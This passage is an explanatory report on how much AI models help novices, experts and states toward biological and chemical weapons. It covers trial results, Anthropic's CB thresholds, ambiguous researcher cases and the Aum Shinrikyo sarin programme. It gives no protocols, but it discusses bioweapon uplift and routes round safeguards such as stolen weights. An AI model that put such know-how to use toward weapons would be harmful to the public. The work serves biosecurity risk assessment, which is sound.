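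### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on AI and practical skill is the 153-person trial mentioned in the first section, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the usual safety classifiers.

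Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone, with only harmless materials, on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. AI users succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and AI users finished about six days sooner. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked in the last four tasks.

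After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have no effect or make success less likely. Because they had not planned this analysis in advance, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The most plausible reading is still that AI helps modestly, given how consistently AI users got further.

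The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants also had trouble using the models well. On the hardest task, the models often recommended the wrong ingredients, and novices had little basis for doubting the advice. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

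### From mid-2025 models to those of 2026

The same novices would probably do better with today's models, but nobody knows by how much. Newer models should make fewer of the errors that held people back, and people have had another year to learn to use them. Learning a procedure by watching and practising it will still take time. No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have been published.

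Cost is not the main reason. A member of the trial's team puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money, in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Developers released four frontier models while the trial was running. The team member proposes a new trial about every six months to check quicker tests against real laboratory work.

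The existing trial was also harder than a real plot in some ways and easier in others. Participants had only 156 hours and, unlike a real plotter, could not study at home or ask anyone for help. But they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. These missing steps probably matter more, because a plot can fail at any of them before its first experiment.

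The results of tests on a computer are much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned in the first section. Novices using the models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Yet the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were failing to get some correct answers that the models could give.

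The two results are compatible, because these tests involved no laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at a US national laboratory, argues that AI provides real uplift only when it makes a beginner competent at the practical task. By that standard, most tests of AI in biology do not measure real uplift.

### CB-1 and CB-2

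Developers have to decide what to release without waiting for such trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
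- **CB-2** covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it says it cannot be fully confident either way. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Anthropic believes that without its safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors and materially raise an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon.

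The strongest evidence for that concern came from a defensive exercise in which six small teams planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI, and three of the six biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, while the teams took 16 hours.

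This is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so no team worked without it for comparison, and the time saved is the graders' estimate. Nobody tested the teams' plans in a laboratory or a field.

Other tests exposed weaknesses that matter more in practice. Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious mistakes. It also presented sourced and invented numbers with equal confidence, so users had to recalculate them to be sure, which a trained chemist can do but a beginner usually can't.

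Anthropic is judging its own product, and has reasons both to advertise the product's power and to justify its release. Even so, it has been consistently cautious across models about how much they might help experts. It judged that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise.

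### Working scientists with unclear aims

The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve people who already had much of what novices lack. The bird flu researcher described earlier probably had access to samples of the virus. Another user's grant application described laboratories built for dangerous pathogens. A model that saves such people a month of reading or planning removes a real delay.

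These researchers' intentions are much harder to establish. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm. One proposal described its virus research as civilian but placed it at a military institute. In another case, a researcher told Claude to keep the identities of toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Either could be part of a weapons programme, but military institutes also do defensive research, and scientists have ordinary reasons for keeping results from rivals.

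Scientists in a weapons programme may not know that their work is for weapons. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A filter that screens for hostile intent would find none in their questions.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes that check who users are. Such checks would stop an unknown person with a false identity more reliably than a scientist at a respected institute whose government has a secret purpose. They would also slow honest scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent attack.

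### What $69 million bought Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the $69 million sarin programme mentioned in the first section, had the money, the intent and some of the scientists. It also had land, companies that could buy equipment for it, and legal status as a religion, which made the police reluctant to investigate.

The biological programme came first and failed. The sect released what it believed were deadly agents several times in the early 1990s, and nobody is known to have died. Its sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in Tokyo in 1995, and injured thousands. Those attacks fell far short of the sect's plans. It had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked as intended.

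On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the sect's compound, and the sect destroyed most of its stock to keep its work secret. In March, expecting a police raid, its chemists hurriedly made a small, impure batch for the attack in Tokyo.

A modern model might have removed some of these obstacles. The sect couldn't hire outside specialists without revealing its plans, but it could have secretly asked questions of an open-weight model on its own computers. The model might have caught errors that the sect's scientists missed. It might also have let fewer people do the same work, leaving fewer who could talk. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can help novices operate specialised biological software and help experts test many more designs on a computer.

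But a model could not have fixed much of what went wrong. The sect promoted people for loyalty, and its leader's changing demands set the pace. A leader who ignores his own scientists may also ignore a model's advice to be patient. The sect also had to run a physical factory, and its leaks alarmed the neighbours. Better advice could even have encouraged the sect to attempt something larger, which would have been harder to hide.

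AI would probably have made Aum more dangerous without making it competent. Its few trained scientists would have gained the most, since they knew enough to use good advice and recognise some of the bad advice. A more disciplined group with the same money would gain more than Aum.

### Who gains most

An invented example shows why the same advice helps some actors more than others. Suppose a model raises an actor's chance of having the necessary knowledge from 10% to 50%. If a novice has a 20% chance of managing each of the other five requirements, the novice's overall chance of success rises from 1 in 31,250 to 1 in 6,250. If a team in an equipped laboratory has a 90% chance of managing each, its overall chance rises from about 6% to 30%. Both become five times as likely to succeed, but the danger from the team grows far more.

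Novices may still matter because they are so numerous. If a thousand tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from about 3% to 15%. That is still below the risk from the single team, and a thousand serious attempts would be extraordinary. The number of attackers matters much more for fraud and simple computer crime, where an attacker needs little beyond the model and can easily try again. Novices also gain the most there, relative to what they could do before.

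Across the harms compared here, skilled people who are short of staff probably gain the most from AI. They can tell good answers from bad, and agents do the work they couldn't hire people to do. The clearest case is the activist who ran a month of intrusions almost alone. A small group of trained biologists would gain in a similar way, but less, because agents can't yet do their laboratory work.

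States gain proportionally less from AI because they already employ specialists, but they can do the most with it because they have laboratories, materials and legal cover, and can keep a project going for years. Anthropic also thinks that a determined and capable state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

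As AI advice gets cheaper, the barriers outside AI become more important. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the sequence, and even perfect advice doesn't remove the need to obtain the DNA. The US government published a framework for such screening in 2023, but CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.
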